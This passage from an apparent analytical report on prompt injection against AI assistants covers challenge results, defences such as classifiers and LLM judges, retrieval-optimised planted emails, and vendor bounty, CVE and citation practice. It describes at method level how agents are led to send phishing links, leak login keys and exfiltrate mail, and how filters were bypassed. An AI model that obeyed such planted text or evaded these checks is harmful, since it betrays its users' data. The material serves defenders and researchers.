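The challenge had four levels and varied the model, the defence and how the assistant retrieved emails. It used five defences. The first marked outside text so that the model could tell it apart from instructions. The second was a classifier trained to detect injected instructions. The third checked the model's internal activity for signs that it had drifted from the user's task. The fourth was an LLM judge, a separate language model that reads the text and decides whether it contains an attack. The fifth combined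 the other four.

In all, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different prompts. In fewer than 1 per cent of submissions, the email reached the model, got past the defence and produced the forbidden action. The LLM judge was the best single defence, but combining all the defences worked better.

This 1 per cent and the 73.54 per cent can both be right, because they were measured under different conditions. The challenge counted every attempt, including early guesses and repeats, and nearly all of them faced a defence designed to stop them. The mailbox team had worked out its method before it started counting, and its 73.54 per cent is for assistants with no added defence. Even 1 per cent of 461,640 attempts would be about 4,600 successful emails. A company that runs an assistant needs to know whether a determined person can get through at all, which an average over hundreds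 of thousands of attempts doesn't show.

The ranking of defences also depends on what the emails contain. Language models used as detectors did poorly against false claims about the mailbox, and the attack still succeeded in about 70 per cent of trials. These detectors can recognise an order that doesn't belong in an email, but they have more trouble with a plausible claim about the mailbox because the text alone doesn't show whether it is true.

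The main strength of *LLMail-Inject* is the range of its attacks, which hundreds of people wrote while adjusting to the defences they faced. However, they attacked an assistant that nobody uses, and a commercial product may have different tools and filters, which its maker may change without notice. The organisers also replayed submissions on newer models. This can show whether an old email still works, but not what participants would have written if they had faced the newer model from the start.

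### Does the assistant ever retrieve the email?

Many tests of prompt injection make sure that the model reads the planted text. For example, the user asks about the latest email, and that email is the attacker's. But in a mailbox with thousands of messages, an assistant that searches for relevant passages may never find it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues measured how much protection this gives.

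They used 11 public collections of documents, including financial questions, scientific abstracts and encyclopaedia entries. The largest holds 8.8 million documents. From each collection they took 100 questions, planted one text for each question and checked whether that text was among the five documents the search returned. The search ranked documents by cosine similarity, as in Ravia's account of Copilot.

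Suppose *s*₅ is the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document. A planted text *p* reaches the model only if

sim(question, *p*) > *s*₅.

A text that contained only the attacker's instructions never met this condition in any of the 11 collections. The researchers then used an automated search to find a short string of words to put in front of the instructions that would bring the whole text closer to the question. Five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval in most collections. In the harder ones, about 15 tokens usually brought the retrieval rate above 80 per cent. With a commercial embedding model, the search cost as little as $0.21 per question.

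How well the genuine documents answered the question affected whether the attack succeeded, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, *s*₅ averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. An employee is therefore somewhat safer asking about a subject that many emails closely match than about one the mailbox hardly covers.

The finding that plain instructions were never retrieved may not apply to real attacks, because the planted text had nothing to do with the questions and few real attackers would plant such text. Aim Labs gave its EchoLeak email headings on common office subjects and needed no automated search. Chang and colleagues also tried copying the user's question into the planted text. This did poorly in some of the public collections, but in four of the five kinds of attack they later tried, the mailbox search always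 retrieved the email.

### From retrieval to action

For that mailbox, the researchers used one employee's emails from the Enron archive, a large collection of real company mail often used in research. They had a language model write ten questions that this employee might ask, and planted one email for each. An assistant then searched the mailbox and acted on what it found. The researchers repeated each test five times.

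The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the planted email combined the user's question with the optimised words. The search returned that email in at least 98 per cent of these tests.

| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run the attacker's program, with one agent | 2% | 22% |
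| Run the attacker's program, with several agents | 80% | 36% |

Retrieving the email was necessary for the attack but far from sufficient. With one agent, GPT-4o almost never ran the attacker's program, even with the email in its context. With several agents, it did so in 80 per cent of runs and sent out the user's login keys. Chang and colleagues suggest this happened because the agent running the program never saw the email or the user's question, only a request from another agent that it had no reason to reject.

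The attacker in this study had two advantages, knowing the question in advance and being able to query the embedding model that the search used. Rewording the question reduced retrieval by less than 10 per cent in most collections, and preparing for several wordings restored it, but the attacker still had to guess the subject. Words optimised for one small embedding model led to retrieval only 10 per cent of the time on OpenAI's, although words optimised for OpenAI's model also worked on most others. Vendors often don't say which model they use, as Aim Labs found with Copilot.

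Chang and colleagues tested no deployed products. They acknowledge that they left out searches that combine embeddings with keyword matching, and searches that re-rank the results before the model reads them, either of which might have kept the planted email from reaching the model. Their results apply most directly to assistants that search a mailbox to answer a question. If an assistant processes every message as it arrives, the attacker's email reaches the model without having to match a search.

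## Who is credited, and what the vendor says went wrong

"Attribution" of a flaw in an assistant can mean credit for finding it or the vendor's account of what caused it. Microsoft credited Aim Labs with finding EchoLeak but called the flaw "AI command injection", while Aim Labs had called it an "LLM scope violation". A vendor's account of the cause can affect who gets credit, because the vendor has to decide what a flaw is before it can tell whether two people have found the same one.

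### Names in an advisory

In their security advisories, vendors usually credit whoever found the flaw. Microsoft's advisory for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) acknowledges Aim Labs and a person called Arantes, listed as "with Microsoft". *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* (Abdullahi, 2025) mentions Microsoft's thanks to Aim Labs but not to Arantes.

Microsoft doesn't explain what Arantes did. Arantes may have found the flaw independently, found a variant of it while investigating the report, or helped reproduce it. So the advisory confirms that Aim Labs found EchoLeak, but not whether it was the only finder.

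A CVE record can be more exact, because its optional credits field can list a role for each name. A finder discovers the flaw and a reporter notifies the vendor. Other roles cover analysts, coordinators, sponsors, software tools and the people who write, review or check the fix. A listed role would show whether Anshuman Goel, the Microsoft employee acknowledged for CoSnitch, found that flaw or worked on its repair. The EchoLeak record reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE refers readers to Microsoft's advisory.

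Many vendors receive reports through a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The platform may try to reproduce the attack before passing the report on, as Bugcrowd did with ZombieAgent. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies up to August 2025 and found that 40 per cent offered payment for valid reports and 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting a flaw.

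A bounty's size is a poor guide to how serious a flaw is. Anthropic paid Aonan Guan $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10. Bounties for BragJack ranged from $600 to $7,000, though the attack was similar on all the products. Budgets also differ widely. Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025 across all its programmes, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

Google also requires finders to give it time to repair a flaw before they publish, as a condition of payment, but adds that "we buy bugs, not silence" (*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, 2024). It has since decided to publish some reports itself. Under the policy in Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a report submitted from 1 December 2026 that earns $10,000 or more will automatically become public, at least 30 days after the fix. Finders can propose edits, and they can stay anonymous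 because many don't want their name next to a sum of money. Outsiders will be able to read the original report without depending on the finder's marketing, but sometimes won't know whose work it was.

### Two reports of one flaw

When several people report the same flaw, Google pays on the principle that "first reporter wins". Other vendors may also refuse to pay for a flaw they already know about, as Anthropic did with Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack on Claude. Vendors can share an acknowledgment more easily than a bounty, and Microsoft named three people for CoSnitch.

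When Google announced its new publication policy, it said it was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, with researchers using AI agents both to find flaws and to write the reports. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* on 5 October 2026 that Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme because a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers.

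Duplicate reports are harder to identify for prompt injections than for conventional bugs. Two reports of the path traversal behind ChatMate would point to the same unchecked input. But suppose one researcher gets private mail out of an assistant through an image, and another does it through a calendar entry. The second report is a duplicate if the vendor defines the flaw as the model following planted text, but a new finding if the vendor defines it by how the data got out.

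Microsoft assigned ReLeak three CVEs, one for each route by which data could leave. Anthropic defined the vulnerability in Claude for Chrome more broadly and tracked Manifold's forged click under LayerX's earlier ClaudeBleed report. A broad definition is often closer to the underlying cause, but it gives later finders less credit and so less reason to report privately. A narrow definition credits each finder, but the vendor may block one route after another without fixing how the attack gets in.

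### What the four vendors accept

In August 2023, Microsoft introduced severity rules for AI flaws to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing reports (Microsoft, 2023). In a November 2024 version, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect. An attack that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user is Critical if it requires "no user interaction (e.g., zero click)" and Important if the victim has to click. An attack that only changes what the assistant tells the user is a "Content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI. Extracting the assistant's standing instructions is "Not in scope".

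Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Press accounts of its scope seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But heise's *Google* reports that a prompt injection qualifies if the victim cannot see it and it changes the state of their account. The likely explanation is that Google excludes injections that only produce bad content and accepts those with a security effect.

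TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the top bounty category as "attacks that modify the state of the victim's account or data". Google also rewards reports of sensitive data theft and of "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment", which presumably includes false entries in Gemini's memory. It pays up to $20,000 for changes to an account or its data in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data. Bonuses for a good report and a novel attack can raise the maximum to $30,000.

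The programme grew out of an earlier one for abuse risks. A March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines a security vulnerability as a case "where an identified loophole requires a fix". An abuse risk is often part of a useful feature, so Google would keep the feature and add protections around it. Indirect prompt injection fits both descriptions, since a mail assistant has to read mail from strangers to be useful.

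On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for harmful flaws "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers planted text that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, but the attack "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds. OpenAI also has a Security Bug Bounty, and its staff can move reports between the two, so the theft of a user's mail could count as a safety issue, a security flaw or both. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum safety payment at $7,500.

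Anthropic opened its HackerOne bounty to the public in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*. In the bounty's rules, Anthropic asks for vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes "Issues related to model content and responses", including jailbreaks and hallucinations, which it invites people to email instead. It also runs the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists conventional faults such as privilege escalation and cross-site request forgery.

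An injection that makes Claude leak a file involves both code and a model's response, so it isn't clear from these categories where it belongs. In practice, Anthropic has paid for reports of some, including Guan's attack and the bypasses Elad Meged found in Claude Code.

Vendors classify the same mistake differently depending on the harm it causes. An assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email might send the user's mail to a stranger, or it might announce a false request from the user's manager. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all accept the theft as a reportable flaw, and Anthropic has paid for comparable ones. Microsoft treats the false announcement as a content issue. The other three would probably exclude it unless the finder could show a further harm, such as a lasting change to memory.

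Vendors are more likely to accept reports of prompt injection than of jailbreaking. Piao and colleagues found that ten of the 14 vendors whose policies mentioned prompt injection accepted it, compared with three of the 11 whose policies mentioned jailbreaking.

### Cause, CVE and severity for a hosted assistant

Microsoft's public explanation of EchoLeak's cause is a single sentence in the advisory and a code from CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. The August 2025 copy of the record in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists CWE-77, command injection. By 20 February 2026 Microsoft had changed the code to CWE-74, a broader class covering many kinds of injection.

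Both classes describe a failure to neutralise "special elements", meaning characters that the receiving program treats as commands. That description fits the link notation in EchoLeak that Microsoft's filter failed to recognise, but not the text that steered the model, which was a polite request in ordinary English with no special characters to remove. CWE-1427, which covers untrusted input in a language model's prompt, is a closer match for that text.

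Microsoft used the command-injection code again in its record for SearchLeak, published on 4 June 2026. Someone searching a database for one class of flaw could therefore find SearchLeak and miss EchoLeak. The codes are too coarse to show which step of an attack the vendor regarded as the fault.

CVEs were originally most useful for software that customers install, because customers can use the number to find the update they need. With a hosted assistant, they have no update to install. EchoLeak's CVE record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", and Microsoft says in the SearchLeak advisory that the CVE's purpose is "to provide further transparency". Under a policy it announced in June 2024, Microsoft issues CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything.

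The attacks on the other three companies' assistants have fewer known CVEs. SafeBreach listed none for the notification attack on Gemini, and the one Anthropic assigned for Claude Code concerns a program that people install. Customers can look up several of Copilot's past flaws in a public database, but may have to rely on researchers' posts to learn about similar flaws in Gemini or ChatGPT.

Severity ratings aren't uniform either. Microsoft's 2024 rules would rate SearchLeak Important because it needed a click, but the advisory rates it Critical. Microsoft may have revised the rules since then. It also describes them as guidelines and considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

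Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows 7.5. The lower score is for a remote attack that needs no user interaction, causes a serious loss of confidential data, does no other harm and affects only the component that has the flaw. People who agree on every step of the attack can still score it differently, depending on whether they treat Copilot and the user's mailbox as separate components. If they do, the damage spreads beyond the flawed component and the formula gives 8.6. Adding a minor loss of integrity, for instance because the attacker can alter some data, raises the score to 9.3.

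### Why vendors keep the rules narrow

In 2024 Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the session of the person who types them. It is hard to tell when two are duplicates. Any model may also have an infinite number of them, so fixing them all may be impossible.

The first reason doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people. The other two do, because an attacker can reword a planted email as easily as a jailbreak. Google accepts reports of injections only when they affect an account or its data, which gives it a definite event to check. Meged's objection to paying for each bypass separately also applies here.

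Google also explains that its staff may be unable to reproduce a genuine attack because a model can respond differently to the same input. They can't tell a mistaken report from an attack that works once in a hundred attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01, 20 attempts give an 18 per cent chance, and it takes about 300 to reach 95 per cent. For *p* = 0.5, five attempts give 97 per cent.

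OpenAI's 50 per cent rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that would be practical for a criminal. Twenty emails that each have a 10 per cent chance of success give an 88 per cent chance that at least one will work. OpenAI put the success rate of the email from ShadowLeak at 50 per cent, so it would just qualify. But if researchers each tried an attack with exactly that success rate ten times, about 38 per cent of them would see fewer than five successes. OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a number of trials.

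Piao and colleagues collected the reasons vendors gave in their policies for excluding issues. The most common were that the finder had not shown enough impact (eight vendors) and that the behaviour was expected of a model (seven). Five cited poor reproducibility, and two said a patch was not possible. OpenAI, for example, excluded issues that "cannot be fixed directly". That is a reasonable ground for not paying a bounty, which rewards a specific repair, but a weaker one for keeping no record of the problem, because customers can limit what an assistant can access even when its maker can't fix the model.

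Researchers have repeatedly asked for wider rules. Google summarised their feedback in 2024 as "do more". Piao and colleagues compared the policies with academic papers and reported incidents, and concluded that vendors had lagged behind both. They also cite earlier studies in which bug hunters complained of slow replies, disputes over severity and little feedback. About two thirds of the policies that mention AI promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

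### A report that GitHub closed and reopened

GitHub first closed Guan's report on its Copilot Agent as a known issue, which would have left him without a bounty, then reopened it and paid him.

Paying for Guan's findings was the better decision, because they included specific gaps in Copilot's defences that GitHub could act on. GitHub did have reason to see the general problem as known, since researchers had been publishing prompt injections for years. It still only partly accepted the report, eventually labelling the problem an "architectural limitation", which describes a drawback of the design rather than a bug that will soon be patched. According to Piao and colleagues, GitHub's written policy also lets it "accept the low risk as a security/usability tradeoff" for some AI issues.

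### Adversa's unanswered report on Grok

In August 2026 the security company Adversa published a technique for hiding instructions from an assistant's safety checks. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) credits Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky with finding it. He used it to make Grok, xAI's assistant, leak a user's private data after the user asked it about a web page, and to make Gemini produce restricted content for the person typing to it.

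Adversa reported the findings to xAI on 3 June 2026 and tried on 4 and 10 August to coordinate publication. Adversa says it had received no reply when SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* appeared. On 20 August, 78 days after the first report, SC Media relayed an Ars Technica report that Grok was still leaking data. Neither article quotes xAI. As of these reports, xAI had not credited Adversa, stated a cause or repaired the flaw. Publishing a working attack puts Grok's users at some risk, but it also lets them be careful about which pages they ask Grok to read, and xAI had given Adversa no repair date to wait for.

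Adversa said it couldn't disclose the Gemini finding to Google because jailbreaks are outside the scope of Google's programme. That exclusion fits what Adversa demonstrated on Gemini, where the attacker and the user were the same person. But Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback function in its products, so Adversa could have told the company that way, though without a bounty or an agreed publication date. If Adversa had used the technique to take another person's data from Gemini, the finding would apparently have been within scope.

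The attack's success rate against Gemini had fallen by August. SecurityWeek reports that Adversa didn't know whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both. Google may have weakened the attack deliberately or by accident, and its rules did not require it to tell anyone.

### Credit and cause, case by case

A dash means that the detail is not known. The causes are those given by the vendors, which often differ from the finders' explanations.

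| Case | Finder | Credit from the vendor | CVE | Cause or classification given by the vendor | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | Aim Labs | Aim Labs; Arantes of Microsoft | CVE-2025-32711 | AI command injection | — |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft) | Varonis | — | CVE-2026-42824 | Command injection | — |
| CoSnitch (Microsoft) | Varonis, possibly others | Lior Adar of Varonis; Spandan Pokhrel; Anshuman Goel of Microsoft | CVE-2026-24301 | — | — |
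| ChatMate (Microsoft) | Ori Lahav, Rubrik | — | CVE-2026-32193 | — | $48,000 |
| ReLeak (Microsoft) | Cato AI Labs | — | CVE-2026-124115, CVE-2026-124132, CVE-2026-78501 | — | — |
| RovoBlast (Atlassian) | Varonis | — | — | Comparable to phishing; user supplies untrusted content | — |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | Radware | "External researchers", unnamed | — | Comparable to a customer lying to staff | — |
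| Theft between sites on Atlas (OpenAI) | Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Report declined | — | No full end-to-end prompt injection | — |
| Notification attack (Google) | Or Yair, SafeBreach | — | None listed | — | — |
| Comment and Control: Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Aonan Guan and colleagues | — | None by 15 April 2026 | — | $1,337 |
| Comment and Control: Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Aonan Guan and colleagues | — | None by 15 April 2026 | Rated 9.4; for trusted pull requests only | $100 |
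| Comment and Control: Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Aonan Guan and colleagues | — | None by 15 April 2026 | Known issue, then architectural limitation | $500 |
| Letter-by-letter theft (Anthropic) | Ayush Paul | — | — | Already found by its own staff | None |
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Manifold Security | — | — | Part of the earlier ClaudeBleed report | — |
| Data theft through Grok (xAI) | Rony Utevsky, Adversa | No reply | — | No reply | — |

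## How to cite research published by a security company

Most published reports of attacks on AI assistants come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Their research also serves as advertising, so anyone citing it has to separate what the researchers observed from how their employer presents it.

### Cato's product and Cato's research

Cato Networks (2026) announced AgentSense, a product to counter indirect prompt injection, on 17 November 2026. Sixteen days later, the company published ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cato AI Labs both developed the product and found the flaws. In the product announcement, Itay Ravia, the head of Cato AI Labs, cited EchoLeak, which his own team had discovered, as one example of the danger.

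Microsoft finished fixing the ReLeak flaws on 15 November, two days before the product launch. Cato may have timed the research to support the product, but the dates also fit ordinary coordinated disclosure, in which the finder publishes after the last fix. Either way, Microsoft's CVE numbers and fixes are good evidence that the attacks worked.

But ReLeak is not evidence that AgentSense works. Cato Networks claims that the product can stop injections that match no known pattern, but the announcement contains no test results. It uses the future tense to describe one of the product's two main functions, checking whether an agent has strayed from its task. Cato also offered $10,000 each to the first three eligible people to defeat the product. The outcome will be informative only if Cato publishes how many people tried.

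### What the commercial interest can affect

A security company has good reason to test products its customers use. Copilot was the target of EchoLeak, ChatMate, ReLeak and three of Varonis' attacks, but that doesn't mean it's less safe than its rivals. Researchers haven't tested all assistants equally, and Microsoft publishes CVEs for flaws in hosted services that other companies might fix without one.

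Whoever finds a flaw also names it. Memorable names such as "EchoLeak" and "ZombieAgent" help readers but don't indicate how serious a flaw is. Technical terms can also serve a commercial purpose. Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation", recommended Aim's product against it, and wrote that existing public guardrails did not stop such attacks. The term may still be useful, but a writer who adopts it should attribute it to Aim Labs. The claim about guardrails needs its own evidence, because Microsoft's confirmation of the flaw doesn't cover it.

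Severity language also needs care. Ravia describes EchoLeak as a "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity". In security, a loss of integrity means that someone has altered data, whereas EchoLeak copied data out. In the CVE record, Microsoft accordingly rates the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as low.

Journalists can also confuse severity ratings, so a rating should be cited with the name of the scale and of whoever applied it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* contrasts Varonis' "critical" rating for SearchLeak with Microsoft's CVSS score of 6.5, although Microsoft also rated the flaw critical on its own scale.

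Companies can also exaggerate how many people were at risk. When Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, it cited ChatGPT's 5 million paying business users to show the potential scale of exposure. The attack it demonstrated could affect only people who had connected Gmail to Deep Research and asked it to read their mail, and Radware doesn't estimate how many people that was. Radware also warned that companies relying only on the vendor's protections were leaving themselves exposed, but in the legal notice at the end of the announcement, it lists that warning as a forward-looking statement, which actual results could contradict.

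### Ranking the corroboration

A security company's account of a flaw it found is more believable when someone with different interests confirms part of it. The product's vendor is usually the best source for confirming that the flaw existed, because it can inspect its own systems and has little to gain from admitting a fault.

| Rank | Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
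| 1 | The vendor's advisory, or a CVE assigned by the vendor | Microsoft on EchoLeak | Most steps of the attack and its success rate |
| 2 | A repair confirmed by the vendor | OpenAI marking ShadowLeak as resolved | What the vendor changed |
| 3 | Reproduction by someone else | Bugcrowd on ZombieAgent | Whether the attack works under other conditions |
| 4 | A recording | Rubrik's video of ChatMate | Failed attempts, and anything simulated |
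| 5 | The finder's word alone | Radware's 100 per cent success rate for ShadowLeak | Whether others would get the same result (OpenAI reported 50 per cent) |

Microsoft itself assigned EchoLeak's CVE number. The severity rating in the CVE record ends with three codes. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), which covers another Copilot flaw with the same rating, explains that they mean exploit code is "unproven", an official fix exists and the report is "confirmed". "Unproven" describes the available attack code, not whether the flaw is real.

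These codes also produce a second score. The CVSS formula multiplies the base score of 9.3 by 0.91 for unproven exploit code and by 0.95 for an official fix, then rounds up:

9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 ≈ 8.04, which becomes 8.1.

A database that shows 8.1 for EchoLeak may therefore agree with Microsoft completely.

An advisory confirms few details. Microsoft's single sentence on EchoLeak doesn't explain how the attack got past the classifier or sent data out through Teams, and the evidence for those steps comes from Aim Labs. A writer can say that Microsoft confirmed the flaw, but should credit the account of how it worked to Aim Labs.

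A confirmed repair is slightly weaker evidence, because a vendor can change a product without saying what was wrong with it. The public also often learns of a repair only from whoever found the flaw. For example, the claim that Atlassian fixed RovoBlast comes only from Varonis.

Documents from the same security company can give different details about a fix. In its technical account, Radware dates OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak to early August 2025. In its press release, Radware leaves out the August date and says that OpenAI notified it of the fix on 3 September. A journalist working only from the press release could easily mistake 3 September for the date of the fix.

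Independently reproducing an attack is a better way to check how it works than relying on an advisory, and it can also measure how often the attack succeeds. But outsiders can rarely try this after a server-side fix. An academic paper about an attack does not necessarily reproduce it. Reddy and Gujral call their work on EchoLeak a case study, and they published it in November 2025, six months after Microsoft's repair.

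A recording shows that something happened on a screen at least once, but the researcher has to explain which parts are real. Ori Lahav did this for his ChatMate video when he said he had simulated the attacker's server.

Several articles about one announcement still count as one source. AIAIAI.FYI labels its ReLeak story "Checked against 1 source", but reliance on a single source is harder to notice when a well-known magazine reports the news first. Goldman (2025) broke the EchoLeak story in Fortune, in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, after Aim Security shared it exclusively with the magazine.

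### Claims to be first

In June 2025 Ravia called EchoLeak, "as far as we know", the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application to cause concrete security damage without specific user interaction. Later in the same account he added that the attack did not restrict which data could be stolen. He acknowledged earlier thefts in which the user had to point the chatbot to a malicious source, or in which the attacker could take only limited data. His claim is about a combination of features, so it can be true even if EchoLeak was, as Willison wrote at the time, a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

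In September 2025 Radware announced the "First Zero-Click, Service-Side Vulnerability in ChatGPT". This doesn't contradict Aim Labs's claim, because it concerns a different product and the data left from the AI company's own servers. Radware also mentions earlier zero-click attacks. Its claim to be first holds only with the words "service-side", because a month earlier Zenity had demonstrated AgentFlayer on ChatGPT, an attack it also called zero-click, in which the data left through the victim's browser.

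Later in the same press release, Radware calls ShadowLeak the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data, this time without limiting the claim to ChatGPT. Radware cites no survey of other products to support this much larger claim. Its chief technology officer also says that the attack requires no user action, although the user had to ask Deep Research to study their mail.

Press coverage can drop such qualifications. Ravia's account called EchoLeak the "first known" flaw of its kind, but Infosecurity Magazine called it the first "ever discovered" and attributed that claim to the researchers. TechFinitive's *EchoLeak zero-click vulnerability for Microsoft 365 Copilot AI is a world first* presents EchoLeak as the first AI vulnerability to receive a CVE, which Ravia doesn't claim.

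A security company's claim to be first is usually better left out, since it doesn't help the reader understand how the attack worked or whom it could harm. A writer who needs the claim should attribute it to the company and keep every qualifying word.

### Demonstrations reported as incidents

In a demonstration, researchers attack accounts they control or have permission to use, whereas an incident harms someone who did not agree to the attack. Security researchers call a flaw "exploited in the wild" when someone has used it in a real attack.

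The OECD's AI incident monitor blurred the distinction between a demonstrated attack and a real one in its entry on ZombieAgent. The entry, marked as AI-generated, says that data thefts "had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix in December 2025 and classifies the case as an incident for that reason, but it names no victim. Radware's technical account describes what its researchers made ChatGPT do in tests, and the supposed thefts presumably come from those tests. The page also carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views, so "the OECD reported thefts" would be wrong about both the source and the thefts.

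The same monitor's entry on SearchLeak is better but still ambiguous. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says that the flaw "allowed attackers" to steal data, which a reader could take to mean that attackers did steal it. "Could have allowed" would be clearer.

Some headlines about SearchLeak also described the researchers who reported the flaw as hackers or attackers. TechRadar's article, *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026), has a separate headline for social media that begins "Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot", although the description beneath it credits Varonis. Windows Central's headline is *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026), but its description refers to researchers. Varonis' own account, written by its employee Taler,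 has a title that begins "How We Turned M365 Copilot".

A year earlier, TechRadar had treated EchoLeak the same way in its headline *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Even the title of Reddy and Gujral's academic paper could mislead by calling EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. Although people were using Copilot, Microsoft reported no real attacks.

Statements that nobody has exploited a flaw also need a source and a date. For EchoLeak, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* attributes this statement to Microsoft's disclosure, which is better evidence than Ravia's summary of what Microsoft told his team. The CVE record's history also shows "Exploitation: none", but that entry dates from 11 June 2025, half an hour after the description was added. It reflects what people knew on the day of publication and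 can't rule out an attack discovered later.

### Credit given to the wrong people

Microsoft's advisory credits Aim Labs with discovering EchoLeak, but one automated summary wrongly identifies Reddy and Gujral as the Aim Labs researchers who found it. Their abstract gives their affiliation as George Washington University and describes a case study, which they published five months after Aim Labs' account. The paper was probably mistaken for the original announcement because its title contains the attack's name and the word "first".

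Zenity published AgentFlayer under its own name and presented it at Black Hat in August 2025, but another site credits the attack to HiddenLayer, a different AI security company. Opening the finder's original publication is enough to catch both errors. A second news article may not reveal them, because its writer could have copied the same mistake.

### Model sentences

A good citation names the finder, the product and the date of the test. If the finder hasn't published a test date, the date they reported the flaw to the vendor can be used instead, as long as it is labeled as such. The citation should also state who says the flaw is fixed and whether any real attacks are known. If the finder sells a relevant product, the citation can briefly mention that.

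"Hackers used ZombieAgent to steal data from ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it" fails on nearly all of these points. The following sentences keep to the evidence:

- Radware, which sells security products, reported to OpenAI on 26 September 2025 that a planted email could make ChatGPT leak data from a connected mailbox. Radware says that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, and its account describes tests rather than thefts from real users.
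- Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025 that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data. Microsoft said in its disclosure of June 2025 that customers needed to take no further action and that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media.
- Ori Lahav of the security company Rubrik reported to Microsoft on 10 February 2026 that a document could give an attacker a live conversation with a victim's Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft assigned a CVE to the sandbox escape and fixed it by mid-April 2026, according to Lahav, who does not say whether anyone had used it in a real attack.
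- Cato AI Labs, whose parent company sells protection against prompt injection, reported three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Antipov reports that Microsoft completed the fixes on 15 November 2026 and that Cato knew of no real attacks on 3 December.

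## Why a fix described at publication may not hold later

A citation that dates a fix correctly can still mislead someone who reads it a year later, because vendors keep adding features to their assistants and replacing the models inside them, and researchers keep looking for ways around the latest fix. When people say that an attack "came back", they may mean that the old attack works again, a variant gets past the fix, a new feature has opened another route, or the fix was never complete.

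### Four ways an attack can return

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The old attack works again | None documented |
| A variant gets past the repair | ZombieAgent, which spelled out data once ChatGPT could no longer add it to an address; AgentFlayer, which used a storage service that OpenAI's 2023 check trusted; ReLeak's picture chain, which replaced EchoLeak's Teams relay with Bing; Miggo's calendar event, which Google's classifier missed; the notification attack on Gemini, which obtained a false "yes"; Elad Meged's successive bypasses in Claude Code |
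| A new feature opens another route | ShadowLeak, through Deep Research; AgentForger, through Workspace Agents; GitLost, through Agentic Workflows; ChatMate and ReLeak's other two chains, through Copilot's ability to run code and save files |
| The repair was never complete | Comet, whose first fix failed Brave's retest a day later; Claude for Chrome, where other extensions could still start tasks; BioShocking, where Anthropic's patch failed; Comment and Control, where Anthropic blocked one command and left others; CoSnitch and SearchLeak, if one expects the Reprompt repair to have covered every Copilot link |

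The other cases, such as EchoLeak and RovoBlast, were first reports, so there was no known earlier fix to test. Some placements in the table are also uncertain. If ReLeak's code chain used a remnant of the ChatMate weakness, it belongs in the last row.

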